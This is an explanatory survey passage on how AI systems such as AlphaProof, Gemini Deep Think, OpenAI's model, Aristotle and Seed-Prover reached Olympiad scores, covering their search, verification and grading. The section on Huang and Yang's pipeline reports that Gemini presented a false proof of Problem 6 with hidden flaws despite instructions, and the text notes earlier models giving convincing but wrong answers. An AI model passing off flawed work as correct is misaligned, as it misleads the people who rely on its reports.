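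The correct answer was among the guesses for all four problems. AlphaProof then found proofs for P1, P2 and P6 after two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning on each. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Wieser (2024) announced the result in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a thread on a forum for Lean users, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that students would also have solved far more with three days per problem. The score therefore fairly measures which problems the system could solve, but not how it would have done under contest conditions.

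P2 shows what sort of mathematics was involved. It asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. The only pair is a = b = 1, and the key is to consider the number ab + 1:

1. Neither a nor b shares a factor with ab + 1. By a theorem of Euler's, there is then an exponent k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1 when divided by ab + 1.
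2. Let n be one less than a large multiple of k. Then a(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab, which has the same remainder as 1 + ab, namely 0. So ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b, and by the same argument it divides bⁿ + a.
3. It therefore divides their greatest common divisor. Since that divisor is eventually constant, ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a for every large n.
4. Now let n be a large multiple of k. The two numbers have the same remainders as 1 + b and 1 + a, so ab + 1 must divide both of these. That is possible only if a = b = 1.

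AlphaProof's proof uses the same idea. The rest is fairly routine once someone has thought of ab + 1, but that expression does not appear in the problem. Gowers calls such ideas "magic keys", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's AI reaches milestone in International Mathematical Olympiad*. He had thought finding them was probably a bit beyond AlphaProof, and was surprised that it had done so once or twice.

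The Lean code for P2 looks much stranger than the argument above. In the thread that Wieser started, the mathematician Floris van Doorn noted that the code opens with a proof by induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. All the substance of the proof is then in the first case, and the second case is trivial. The induction is valid but unnecessary, and the penalty of one point per tactic was not enough to remove it. Lean experts added the explanatory comments in the published proofs.

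On P6, which only five contestants solved, AlphaProof repeatedly applied the equation that defines the functions and worked through a long list of cases. Most human solutions first establish general facts about the functions.

Both failures were in combinatorics, AlphaProof's weakest subject on past problems. In P5, a snail has to cross a board with hidden monsters on it, and contestants must find the number of attempts that guarantees success. People easily understand what a strategy for the snail is, but in Lean someone has to define it as a rule that takes everything the snail has learned so far and returns its next path. Myers later wrote complete Lean solutions to both problems. The P5 solution was longer than any existing Olympiad proof in Mathlib's archive, and the P3 solution was longer still. This suggests that the difficulty lay at least partly in the formal language, although the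 length of a Lean proof also depends on its author and on what the library already contains.

The kernel accepted the three proofs that AlphaProof found, and Gowers and Myers gave each of them full marks.

### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and deduces everything it can. For example, if two lines are both parallel to a third, it deduces that they are parallel to each other. It also solves systems of equations relating angles, lengths and ratios. It stops when it has proved the goal or can deduce nothing new.

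Many problems need an extra point that is not in the original diagram. The engine can't add one itself, so the language model suggests it. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method with the first AlphaGeometry. Its example is a triangle ABC in which AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. When the engine gets stuck, the model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can deduce that their angles match. On harder problems, the two programs take turns until the engine reaches the goal. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) also describes this loop.

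The model learned from problems that the developers' software generated. The software draws a random diagram, uses the engine to deduce facts from it, and traces each fact back to the points it depends on. When a proof needs points that the statement doesn't mention, those points become examples of useful additions. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, trained their models on about 300 million such theorems. They started from random diagrams rather than human problems so that the model could not simply memorise Olympiad solutions.

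When the model gave only its most likely suggestion, it and the engine solved 2 of 26 past Olympiad problems that needed extra points. With 32 varied suggestions per problem, but still no search tree, they solved 9. The full system therefore uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most promising attempts at each level. AlphaGeometry 2 runs several such searches in parallel with different models and settings. When an attempt fails, the system saves any facts the engine proved about the original diagram so that the other searches can use them.

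AlphaGeometry 2 keeps the first version's beam search as one of its methods. Trinh and colleagues say that this search uses "the score of each beam as its value function". That score normally reflects the probability the language model assigns to its own suggestions, not a separate estimate of how close the proof is to completion. Chervonyi and colleagues do not describe a learned value function like AlphaProof's. They did not use reinforcement learning, and mention it only as a possible improvement. AlphaGeometry 2 therefore searches extensively with a model trained purely by next-token prediction.

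A learned value function does not seem essential in geometry. On 30 Olympiad problems, the rival system TongGeometry solved 28 without its value function and 30 with it. AlphaGeometry 2 also solved all 30. On a larger set of 50 problems, drawn from every Olympiad between 2000 and 2024, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42, while its engine alone solved 16.

Problem 4 at the 2024 contest concerns a triangle ABC and the centre I of the circle that touches its three sides. Contestants had to prove that two angles add up to 180°. People would typically use trigonometry or coordinates. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on the line BI so that the angle AEB is a right angle. This creates several pairs of triangles with the same shape, from which the engine could deduce the result. Google DeepMind says the system solved the problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal statement. Myers gave the solution full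 marks.

The language model cannot add a false step to these proofs, because it contributes only points and the engine makes every deduction. A bad suggestion wastes time, much as a bad estimate from AlphaProof's value function does. But the engine checks proofs less strictly than Lean's kernel. Some steps depend on how the points are arranged, such as whether the vertices of two triangles run in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, and the system checks these numerically on a diagram instead of deducing them. Trusting a solution therefore means trusting the engine's rules, its code and the diagram, as well as the translation of the problem.

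## How did general language models reach a gold score in 2025?

For the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind set AlphaProof aside and entered a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language from start to finish. Yi Tay, one of the leaders of that effort, later discussed the decision on the Latent Space podcast episode *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*. According to the episode, the team asked whether anyone could reach AGI if a single model couldn't handle the Olympiad, and relying on a single model went against the consensus at the time.

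OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that his company had also turned down formal proof, declining when the IMO emailed about a version of the contest in Lean, a formal proof language, because it was working on general reasoning in natural language. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* collects this and other statements from the two companies.

### Two results with different graders

Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work, announced its result on 19 July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement. The model solved Problems 1 to 5 under the contest's time limits, without tools or internet access. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. Wei said in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that OpenAI had hired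 these graders from outside the company.

OpenAI did not enter the competition (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). Its team waited until the contestants had finished and the problems were online, then gave the problems to the model at about 1 a.m.

Google DeepMind announced its result two days later. Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Gemini designed for long reasoning, had solved the same five problems. The contest's coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they used for students. Professors in Australia typed in the problems as the contest released them.

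Both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician can check them, and there is little reason to doubt either score of 35. It is harder to know what the scores measure. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, described a hypothetical team leader who lets six students work on a problem together, gives them hints, and submits only their best solution. The students would still have written the proof, but a team that might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could win gold this way. Tao therefore warned against simple comparisons when developers choose their own test conditions. A mathematician writing in Scientific American objected similarly to models that generate several solutions and pick the strongest.

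Neither model solved Problem 6. Only 6 of the 630 human contestants earned full marks on it, according to Willison. OpenAI's researchers used a lot of computation on the problem, and the model returned "no answer". This pleased them because mathematicians had complained to Brown about earlier models that gave convincing but wrong answers. Wei said that the model "knew" it had no correct solution, but he declined to explain the set-up in detail. The model may have learned to recognise its own failures, or another part of the system may have rejected its attempts.

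### What the laboratories disclosed about their methods

OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. The new element was progress on hard-to-verify tasks, since earlier reinforcement learning had mostly used tasks with a clear success signal, such as an answer key.

Problem 1 shows the difference. It concerns a triangular grid of points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. Exactly n lines have to pass through all the points. A line is "sunny" if it is not horizontal, vertical or parallel to the line x + y = 0. For every n from 3 upwards, contestants have to find how many of the lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, which a program can check instantly. A proof takes more work:

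1. The edge of the triangle contains 3(n − 1) points. A line that does not run along a side meets the edge at most twice, so n such lines cover at most 2n of those points.
2. If n is more than 3, then 3(n − 1) is more than 2n. At least one line must therefore run along a side, and such a line is never sunny.
3. Removing that line and its points leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny ones. Repeating the step reduces every case to n = 3. In the other direction, adding lines along a side turns any arrangement for n = 3 into one for a larger n.
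4. With n = 3 there are six points and three lines. Going through the cases shows that 0, 1 or 3 lines can be sunny, but not 2.

To train a model to write proofs, developers need a success signal that depends on the argument, because a model could match the answer key by guessing "0, 1 or 3" without proving it. OpenAI did not say what signal it used.

The second factor was longer thinking time. Brown said that o1 thought for seconds, OpenAI's Deep Research agent for minutes, and the Olympiad model for hours. OpenAI also ran computation in parallel. Brown told Sequoia Capital that this had "a multi-agent component", meaning several copies or processes worked on a problem, but he would not describe the technique.

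OpenAI says it did little to prepare the model specifically for the Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the same reinforcement learning system had produced the company's ChatGPT agent and its entry in a programming contest. Brown, however, said the work on general reasoning had involved "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data". Both statements can be true, since a general method can still use a lot of mathematics. But the score alone cannot show how much of the model's ability came from practice on similar proofs and how much carried over from other tasks.

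Google DeepMind disclosed more preparation for the contest. Besides its additional reinforcement learning, Gemini had the worked solutions and general hints that Luong and Lockhart describe. The solutions and hints may not have been necessary. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that Vinay Ramasesh, a Google DeepMind researcher, said a Deep Think system could reach the same score without Olympiad-specific material or instructions.

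Deep Think also uses what Google calls parallel thinking. Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app* quotes Google's description, in which the model generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them over time. The lines of thought can therefore affect one another, unlike separate attempts that are compared only when one is selected. Google later released a faster variation of the Olympiad model to subscribers, which performed at bronze level on the same problems by the company's own evaluation. The Olympiad model's longer reasoning probably explains part of the gap, although the two versions may also differ in other ways.

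| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | General-purpose methods for tasks that are hard to verify | New techniques, with data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving |
| Mathematical material | Curated data, but "very little IMO-specific work" | Curated solutions and general hints |
| Computation during the contest | Hours of reasoning, with several processes in parallel | Hours of reasoning, with several ideas in parallel |
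| Tools and formal checker | None | None |
| Graders | Three former medallists whom OpenAI hired | The contest's coordinators |

The announcements omitted most of what an outsider would need to reproduce either result, including how large the models were, how much computation they used, how many lines of thought ran in parallel, how each system chose the proof it submitted, and what scored written proofs during training.

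### A published method: draft, check and repair

Within months, two researchers outside these laboratories, Huang and Yang (2025), had described a method that anyone can inspect, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had already released to the public, without retraining it. Their program calls the model repeatedly, with different instructions for writing proofs and for checking them. Their method may differ from what either laboratory did, but it shows one way a general model can solve the same five problems.

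The program works as follows:

1. **Draft.** The model writes a solution. Its instructions say that a correct answer with flawed reasoning counts as a failure, and that it should present partial results if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. **Improve.** The model reviews its draft and continues working on it.
3. **Check.** The same model, now with instructions to act as an Olympiad grader, goes through the solution line by line and writes a bug report. It must not correct anything.
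4. **Review the report.** In an optional step, the model looks at each complaint again and deletes any that are mistaken.
5. **Repair.** The model revises the solution in response to the report, and the program returns to the third step.
6. **Accept or reject.** The program accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times. It gives up on one that still has serious faults after many rounds.

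The second step, in which the model reviews its own work, gets around a limit on its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and Huang and Yang found that even a trivial fact could take a few thousand. The model almost always used them all on the first draft, and the drafts they sampled were poor. Asking it to review its work gave it up to 32,768 more tokens, and the solutions noticeably improved.

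The checker sorts faults into two kinds. A critical error breaks the argument, such as inferring from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. With A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 1, that would mean 2 > 3. The checker then skips everything that depends on the faulty step but still examines any independent parts. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The checker treats the step as true and continues, so that one report can cover the whole proof.

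Requiring five passes makes the program strict. If the checker missed a particular error one time in four and the checks were independent, the error would survive all five only about once in a thousand times. But if the checker wrongly objected to a sound proof one time in ten, the proof would fail at least one of five checks about 41 per cent of the time, so the program needs a way to dismiss mistaken objections. The checks also come from one model with one set of instructions, which may miss the same error every time. Huang and Yang say their checker rarely missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often.

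They ran the whole procedure several times on each problem. It solved Problems 1 to 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later with Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5. (They give this as about 85.7 per cent accuracy, though five problems out of six is 83.3 per cent.)

In the first two versions of their paper, they gave Gemini hints for two problems, telling it to try induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. The third step of the proof above uses induction, but the hint leaves out the count of edge points that makes the induction work. In the third version they removed the hints and changed nothing else. Gemini still solved both problems but used more computation.

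Problem 6 defeated the program with all three models. The task is to place rectangular tiles on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column, with as few tiles as possible. Gemini found the obvious arrangement, which needs 4,048 tiles. It then gave a false proof that nobody could do better. The proof assumed that each tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows. A small grid shows the mistake, with letters for tiles and dots for uncovered squares:

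```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Tile C is to the left of the gap in the second row and to the right of the gap in the third. The obvious arrangement would need six tiles on a grid of this size, but this one needs five. On the full grid the minimum is 2,112, about half of Gemini's figure. Gemini presented a solution with hidden flaws, although it had been instructed not to, whereas OpenAI's model returned no answer.

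Huang and Yang offered their proofs as evidence for their Olympiad result. MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, independently ran their code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students. The program scored 94.5 per cent, enough for third place among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7 per cent, which would have placed it 92nd. The code was public before the contest, so its developers could not have adjusted it to the problems.

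### MathArena's test: choose the best of 32

MathArena also tested public models on the 2025 Olympiad. As Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, explain, each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and then judged them in a knockout tournament. It compared two at a time and kept the one it preferred until a single solution remained. Two human judges then graded the winner without knowing which model had written it. MathArena repeated the process four times for each problem and averaged the scores:

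| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| P2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| P3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| P4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| P5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| P6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total out of 42 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

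Every model fell short of the 19 points needed for bronze. Selecting one of 32 attempts still seems to have helped a great deal. One judge looked at some of the rejected solutions and made a rough estimate that the models would probably have scored below 10 per cent without selection.

The result of a knockout depends on how accurately the judging model picks the better of two proofs. If only one of the 32 solutions is correct, it has to win five rounds in a row, so a model that picked the better proof 80 per cent of the time would select it only about a third of the time. If all 32 are wrong, the winner will be wrong however good the judge is.

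The published scores changed between July and the later version of the paper, mainly because MathArena added a model. The Decoder reported in July that Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 13 points. GPT-5, which came out after the contest, took first place with 16, while Gemini's score hardly changed. Sources disagree about Grok 4. The later paper gives it 5 points, or 11.9 per cent, which matches a figure that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quoted in July, but Huang and Yang cite MathArena for 9 points, or 21.4 per cent. Their program scored much higher than either figure, so the discrepancy changes only the size of the improvement.

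Problem 2, in geometry, shows the difference between choosing and repairing drafts most clearly. GPT-5 and Gemini scored zero on it in MathArena's test, and Grok 4 averaged 0.3 points. With Huang and Yang's program, all three models solved it. Repair can turn a promising but faulty draft into a correct proof, even when there is no correct draft to choose.

Huang and Yang conclude that the models already had the necessary ability and that their program brought it out. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the research organisation Epoch AI similarly described Deep Think's result as realising potential that earlier models had shown. The comparison with MathArena supports Huang and Yang's conclusion but does not show how much the program's design contributed. MathArena used 32 drafts and 31 comparisons for each answer, while Huang and Yang say only that they ran their procedure "some number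 of times". If their program used much more computation, that may account for some of the improvement.

### Is "plain language model" a fair name?

Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, called the company's model "a next-word prediction machine" because it had no tools. This is accurate in the sense that the model writes its proof one token at a time, with no Lean kernel to reject a false step and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no explicit tree of partial proofs.

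Like general language models, AlphaProof's policy writes its tactics one token at a time, and AlphaGeometry 2 uses a language model trained only by next-token prediction, yet few people would call either system a plain language model. Knowing how a network produces its output reveals little about what its training favoured or what the rest of the system does with that output.

After reinforcement learning, a language model's next-token probabilities no longer estimate what a person would write next. Suppose nine out of ten human attempts at a problem begin with an approach that fails. A model trained only to predict human text would begin with that approach about nine times in ten. Reinforcement learning would make the successful approach more likely, even though people rarely use it. Both laboratories say they trained their Olympiad models with reinforcement learning, so neither model was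 a next-token predictor in the sense Demski and Brandes meant when they argued that such models are relatively safe.

Selection and repair also change the results without changing the network. Huang and Yang's program is a simple search in which each position is a whole draft, each move is a revision, and a bug report determines whether to continue. AlphaProof searches in much smaller steps, and Lean checks each one. MathArena's knockout provides no guidance during the attempts and only chooses among them at the end. Selection or repair accounts for much of the score in both documented cases, so calling either system a language model is an incomplete description.

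An overseer who sees only a model's selected proof cannot tell how often the model failed. The MathArena judge estimated that a model whose selected proofs earned 38 per cent of the marks might have earned less than 10 per cent with a typical attempt. Anyone relying on single attempts from the same model would need to check them much more carefully.

How far this applies to the two gold-scoring systems depends on details that their developers have kept private. Tworek said that OpenAI used no special evaluation framework for the Olympiad, which might suggest one long chain of thought, while Brown's remark about a multi-agent component suggests several. Both can be true if the parallel processes are part of OpenAI's general system and were not built for the contest. It is still unclear from their remarks whether those processes shared their work, voted, or competed to have their proof submitted.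 Latent Space lists repeated sampling, majority voting and language-model judges among the methods that Tay considers fundamental to reasoning, but does not say which of them Gemini used at the Olympiad. Majority voting could help with the answer to Problem 1, since many attempts can agree on "0, 1 or 3", but it could not directly choose between proofs for Problem 2, which has no short answer to count. A system that ran many attempts at Problem 2 would have needed another way to judge the arguments.

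## How did systems that write formal proofs reach a gold score in 2025?

Two companies used formal proof checkers to check their systems' proofs on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Harmonic's Aristotle proved five of the six. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also proved five, but it finished one of the proofs after the deadline. Both systems reasoned partly in ordinary language, whereas AlphaProof's search had worked only with Lean code.

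### Aristotle's search

Aristotle has a search program for Lean proofs, an informal reasoner that plans in ordinary language, and a geometry solver. The search starts from Lean code in which `sorry` marks the gaps and tries to fill them all. Like AlphaProof, it has a policy and a value function, and according to the *Aristotle* paper, a single language model serves as both. The version Harmonic used on the Olympiad problems had over 200 billion parameters, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion.

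A step can contain several tactics. The model's prompt includes an informal proof, if there is one, and the steps so far, which makes the model less likely to repeat them. The search can also try to prove the negation of a goal and, if it succeeds, abandon that branch.

The value function learns from positions that the search proved, and from nearby positions that it disproved or failed to prove despite a lot of effort. Some of the positions it failed to prove may have been provable, so the value function may learn to underrate good positions. As with AlphaProof, such a mistake can slow the search or make it miss a proof, but it cannot make Lean accept an invalid one.

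### From an informal sketch to a checked lemma

A lemma is a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one. The informal reasoner produces lemmas for the search as follows:

1. It writes an informal proof of the whole theorem.
2. It breaks the proof into lemmas that should each have a short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean, and corrects them when Lean returns errors.
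4. The search tries to prove the lemmas, then the theorem, using any lemmas it has already proved.
5. If the theorem remains unproved, the reasoner receives the list of lemmas with each marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved ones and adds others, either to change the strategy or to break a hard step into smaller ones.

Problem 5 is an example. Alice and Bazza take turns choosing numbers that are zero or greater. After each of Alice's turns, the sum of all the numbers so far must be at most λn, where λ is fixed in advance and n is the number of turns both players have taken so far. After each of Bazza's turns, the sum of the squares of all the numbers must be at most n. A player who cannot move loses, and contestants must find which values of λ let each player force a win.

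Suppose Alice chooses 0 every time until turn 2k − 1, then chooses the largest number allowed. Bazza has chosen k − 1 numbers by then. If their squares add up to q, a standard inequality shows that the numbers themselves add up to at most √((k − 1)q). Bazza will have no legal move if Alice's number is greater than √(2k − q), because the squares will then add up to more than 2k. So Alice wins if:

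```
λ(2k − 1) > √((k − 1)q) + √(2k − q)
```

Alice does not control q, so the proof needs an upper limit on the right-hand side that holds for every q. That limit is k√2. In simplified Lean, the lemma looks like this before anyone has proved it:

```
lemma upper_bound (k q : ℝ) (hk : 1 ≤ k) (h₀ : 0 ≤ q) (h₁ : q ≤ 2 * k) :
    √((k - 1) * q) + √(2 * k - q) ≤ k * √2 := by
  sorry
```

Aristotle first proved its version with calculus, by showing that the expression on the left has a maximum of k√2, at q = 2(k − 1). Aristotle later replaced this proof with a more direct one that used `nlinarith`, the tactic for inequalities that AlphaProof also used.

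Aristotle defined its own function, f(k) = k√2/(2k − 1). Alice can win whenever λ is greater than f(k) for some k. As k grows, f(k) falls towards 1/√2, or about 0.707, so Alice can win for any λ above that. If λ is 0.75, for example, she can win on turn 17, because f(9) is about 0.749.

The informal sketches are often wrong. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an interview with Harmonic's founders, chief executive Tudor Achim said the reasoner makes "enormous quantities of mistakes". Problem 4 concerns an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers where each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before. According to one of Aristotle's sketches, a term was smaller than the previous one, so the sequence would strictly decrease from then on and eventually become constant. But one decrease does not guarantee another, and a strictly decreasing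 sequence can never become constant. Aristotle repaired the argument while translating it into Lean, because Lean requires a precise statement of which terms decrease.

A mistranslated lemma does little harm. If it is false, Lean will not accept a proof of it, and if it is true but irrelevant, the search wastes some time. Mistranslating a main theorem would be much more serious, and Harmonic's staff translated those theorems by hand.

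### Further training and geometry

Aristotle also trains during an attempt. It tries the main problem and its lemmas, retrains the model on records of those searches, and tries again. The lemmas come from Aristotle's own attempts at a proof, whereas AlphaProof practised on variants of the problem written by Gemini. Before the Olympiad, Harmonic found that the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of search. However, the retraining takes extra computation, and Harmonic gives no figures for the improvement.

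The geometry solver follows AlphaGeometry's method of adding points to a diagram and deducing what follows. Its engine, Yuclid, first uses a numerical diagram to find which rules could apply, then tries to prove that they do. Yuclid is up to 500 times as fast as the original AlphaGeometry engine. By itself, it solved 17 of 30 past Olympiad problems and ran out of deductions on the other 13, all in about 0.4 seconds on one processor core.

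### Seed-Prover's drafts and lemmas

*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that reasons at length and then writes a complete Lean proof, rather than building it one tactic at a time. The model writes the lemmas first and the main theorem last. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a mistake in one leaves the others usable. The model then revises its proof using Lean's error messages, the lemmas it has proved and its own summary of earlier attempts. In training, it received a reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise, with a penalty if it failed to write lemmas first.

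Huang and Yang's program also drafts and repairs whole proofs, but its bug reports come from a language model that can miss errors. Lean's feedback is reliable, and it helped a great deal on at least one problem. Problem 2 of the 2022 Olympiad took 8,192 attempts without revision. Seed-Prover solved it in its lightest setting, which makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, for a total of roughly 64 to 256 drafts.

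The medium setting adds a separate round of attempts and revisions for each difficult lemma. The heavy setting, which can run for days, explores the problem more widely:

1. The model proposes about 5,000 conjectures. If the problem asks for an unknown function, for instance, one might be that the function always increases.
2. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, and adds the proved ones to a pool of lemmas. It uses these to suggest more conjectures.
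3. It ranks the lemmas by how hard they were to prove, how long their proofs are and how relevant a language model considers them.
4. It uses a few hundred of the best to attempt the main theorem in the medium setting.

Lemmas that the model rarely proved were often crucial. Aristotle's reasoner starts with a proof of the whole theorem, which may be flawed, while Seed-Prover can collect useful facts before it has an overall plan.

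For geometry, ByteDance built a separate system, Seed-Geometry, which also follows AlphaGeometry's method. ByteDance generated over 230 million problems to train it. The company also trained a value function, but left it out of the final system because its errors could make an extensive search worse. Without it, Seed-Geometry solved 43 of 50 past Olympiad problems, one more than AlphaGeometry 2 had solved on the same set.

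### Was Seed-Prover's score silver or gold?

Seed-Prover had solved four problems by 18 July, the organisers' deadline for AI developers to submit proofs. ByteDance Seed (2025) announced an IMO-certified score of 30 points, which was enough for silver but five points short of gold.

| Problem | Method | Time to a full proof | Lines of Lean | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, combinatorics | Heavy | Four more days after the contest | 4,000 | 2 |
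| P2, geometry | Seed-Geometry | 2 seconds | None | 7 |
| P3, number theory | Heavy | 3 days | 2,000 | 7 |
| P4, number theory | Heavy | 3 days | 4,000 | 7 |
| P5, combinatorics and algebra | Medium | 1 day | Not stated | 7 |
| P6, combinatorics | No search reported | Not solved | None | 0 |

ByteDance's system reaches a gold score only if its late proof of Problem 1 is counted. The abstract of *Seed-Prover* says that the system proved five problems, and *Aristotle* credits it with a gold-medal score. The results in *Seed-Prover* list four problems solved during the contest and the fifth afterwards. In December, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reported that a newer version had proved the same five in 16.5 hours, though by then the problems had been public for five months.

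Seed-Prover earned its two points on Problem 1 for finding the right construction, without proving that nothing else was possible. Lean gives no partial credit, so those points depended on the contest's marking scheme.

The short proof of Problem 1 in the previous section relies on the fact that a line crosses the boundary of a triangle at most twice, unless it runs along a side. This is obvious in a picture but cumbersome to prove in Lean. Aristotle's proof avoids this step by using an algebraic argument about derangements, which are rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place.

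Combinatorics was also Seed-Prover's weakest subject on past Olympiads. It proved 72 of 85 algebra problems and 42 of 55 number theory problems, but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. Its overall success rate of 78 per cent slightly overstates its ability, because few of the test problems were in combinatorics.

### What evidence supports the scores?

Human experts wrote the formal statements for both systems. All five non-geometry problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For each system, a separate language model proposed candidate answers, and the prover then worked on statements that already contained an answer.

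The two companies did not use the same Lean statements of the problems. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, published Lean versions for anyone to use and argued that developers who used different ones would deserve criticism for making their results hard to compare. Achim replied that there had been no official AI competition and so no official Lean statements. Myers believed that the organisers would have supplied them on request. The wording of a statement could affect a problem's difficulty. Problem 1, for example, might be easier for a prover if it were stated using only whole numbers instead of lines in the plane.

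Harmonic has not disclosed how long Aristotle took. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked on the Lean forum and received no reply there. Harmonic announced its result on 28 July, ten days after the deadline ByteDance had to meet, so it is unclear whether Aristotle could have produced its five proofs during the contest.

Harmonic calculated Aristotle's gold score itself, from five solutions checked in Lean, whereas the contest's coordinators marked Gemini's proofs. Lean checks each step more strictly than the coordinators do, but it doesn't check the solution against the original problem, as they do.

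Harmonic's claim that its proofs needed no human checking also needs a qualification. Lean users noticed that the proofs of Problems 3 and 4 used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. The kernel does not check that calculation, so anyone relying on these proofs has to trust Lean's compiler as well.

Meiburg (2025) counted the uses of the tactic on behalf of the company in *Harmonic*, a thread on the Lean forum. Problem 3 had one use, which checked that the largest power of 2 dividing 8 is 2³. Aristotle's two proofs of Problem 4 had four and eleven uses. The Lean developer Kim Morrison reviewed them and thought they were correct, so there is little reason to doubt the theorems. But Myers argued that a proof that needs this kind of review is an informal solution, and said the same of geometry proofs that read facts from a diagram. By that standard,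 Aristotle formally verified only Problems 1 and 5. Achim said that Harmonic could turn the tactic off with little loss of performance.

### How much is search, and how much is language-model reasoning?

Neither system divides neatly into a search program and a language model. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that Aristotle's tree search and informal reasoner are "all LLMs" and do much the same thing at different scales. The lemmas are often hard problems, so the search also has to do a lot of high-level reasoning.

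| | AlphaProof | Aristotle | Seed-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes at each step | One tactic | One or more tactics, with comments | A complete proof with lemmas |
| Ordinary-language reasoning first | No | Yes | Yes, at length |
| What guides the search | A value function | A value function and informal plans | Lean's feedback and a ranking of lemmas |

Harmonic says that its search can prove many Olympiad problems without the informal reasoner, and that the reasoner's lemmas improve the results. It does not say how many of the five 2025 problems the search would have solved alone. Seed-Prover depends more heavily on language-model reasoning, since it has no tree of tactics and writes each draft after a long chain of thought. It searches by revising drafts and collecting lemmas, so it resembles Huang and Yang's program more than AlphaProof. But its success signal, like AlphaProof's,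 is a complete proof that Lean accepts.

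## Have the two approaches become equally capable?

By the end of 2025, formal search systems and natural-language systems had both solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems. Saying the two approaches have converged can mean that they get the same scores, that they can solve equally hard problems, or that one has absorbed the other. The 2025 results are good evidence that the scores are equal, but they are poor evidence of whether the two approaches can solve equally hard problems.

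### Equal scores under different conditions

| System | Score | Time | Human help with the problems | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | 28 | 19 seconds for geometry, 2–3 days for each of the others solved | Experts translated them | Gowers and Myers |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | 35 | Within the contest's limits | Professors typed them in | The contest's coordinators |
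| OpenAI's model (2025) | 35 | Within the contest's limits | None reported | Three former medallists hired by OpenAI |
| Aristotle (2025) | 35 | Not disclosed | Staff translated them | Lean and a geometry checker |
| Seed-Prover (2025) | 30, or 35 with a late proof | Up to 3 days per problem before the deadline | Experts translated them | The organisers certified the 30 points |

Judged only by score, Aristotle matched the language models in 2025. Willison considered Google's 2025 result much more impressive than its 2024 one because a single model had worked within the time limit and without needing the problems translated. But the formal systems also had to produce proofs in which Lean could check every step.

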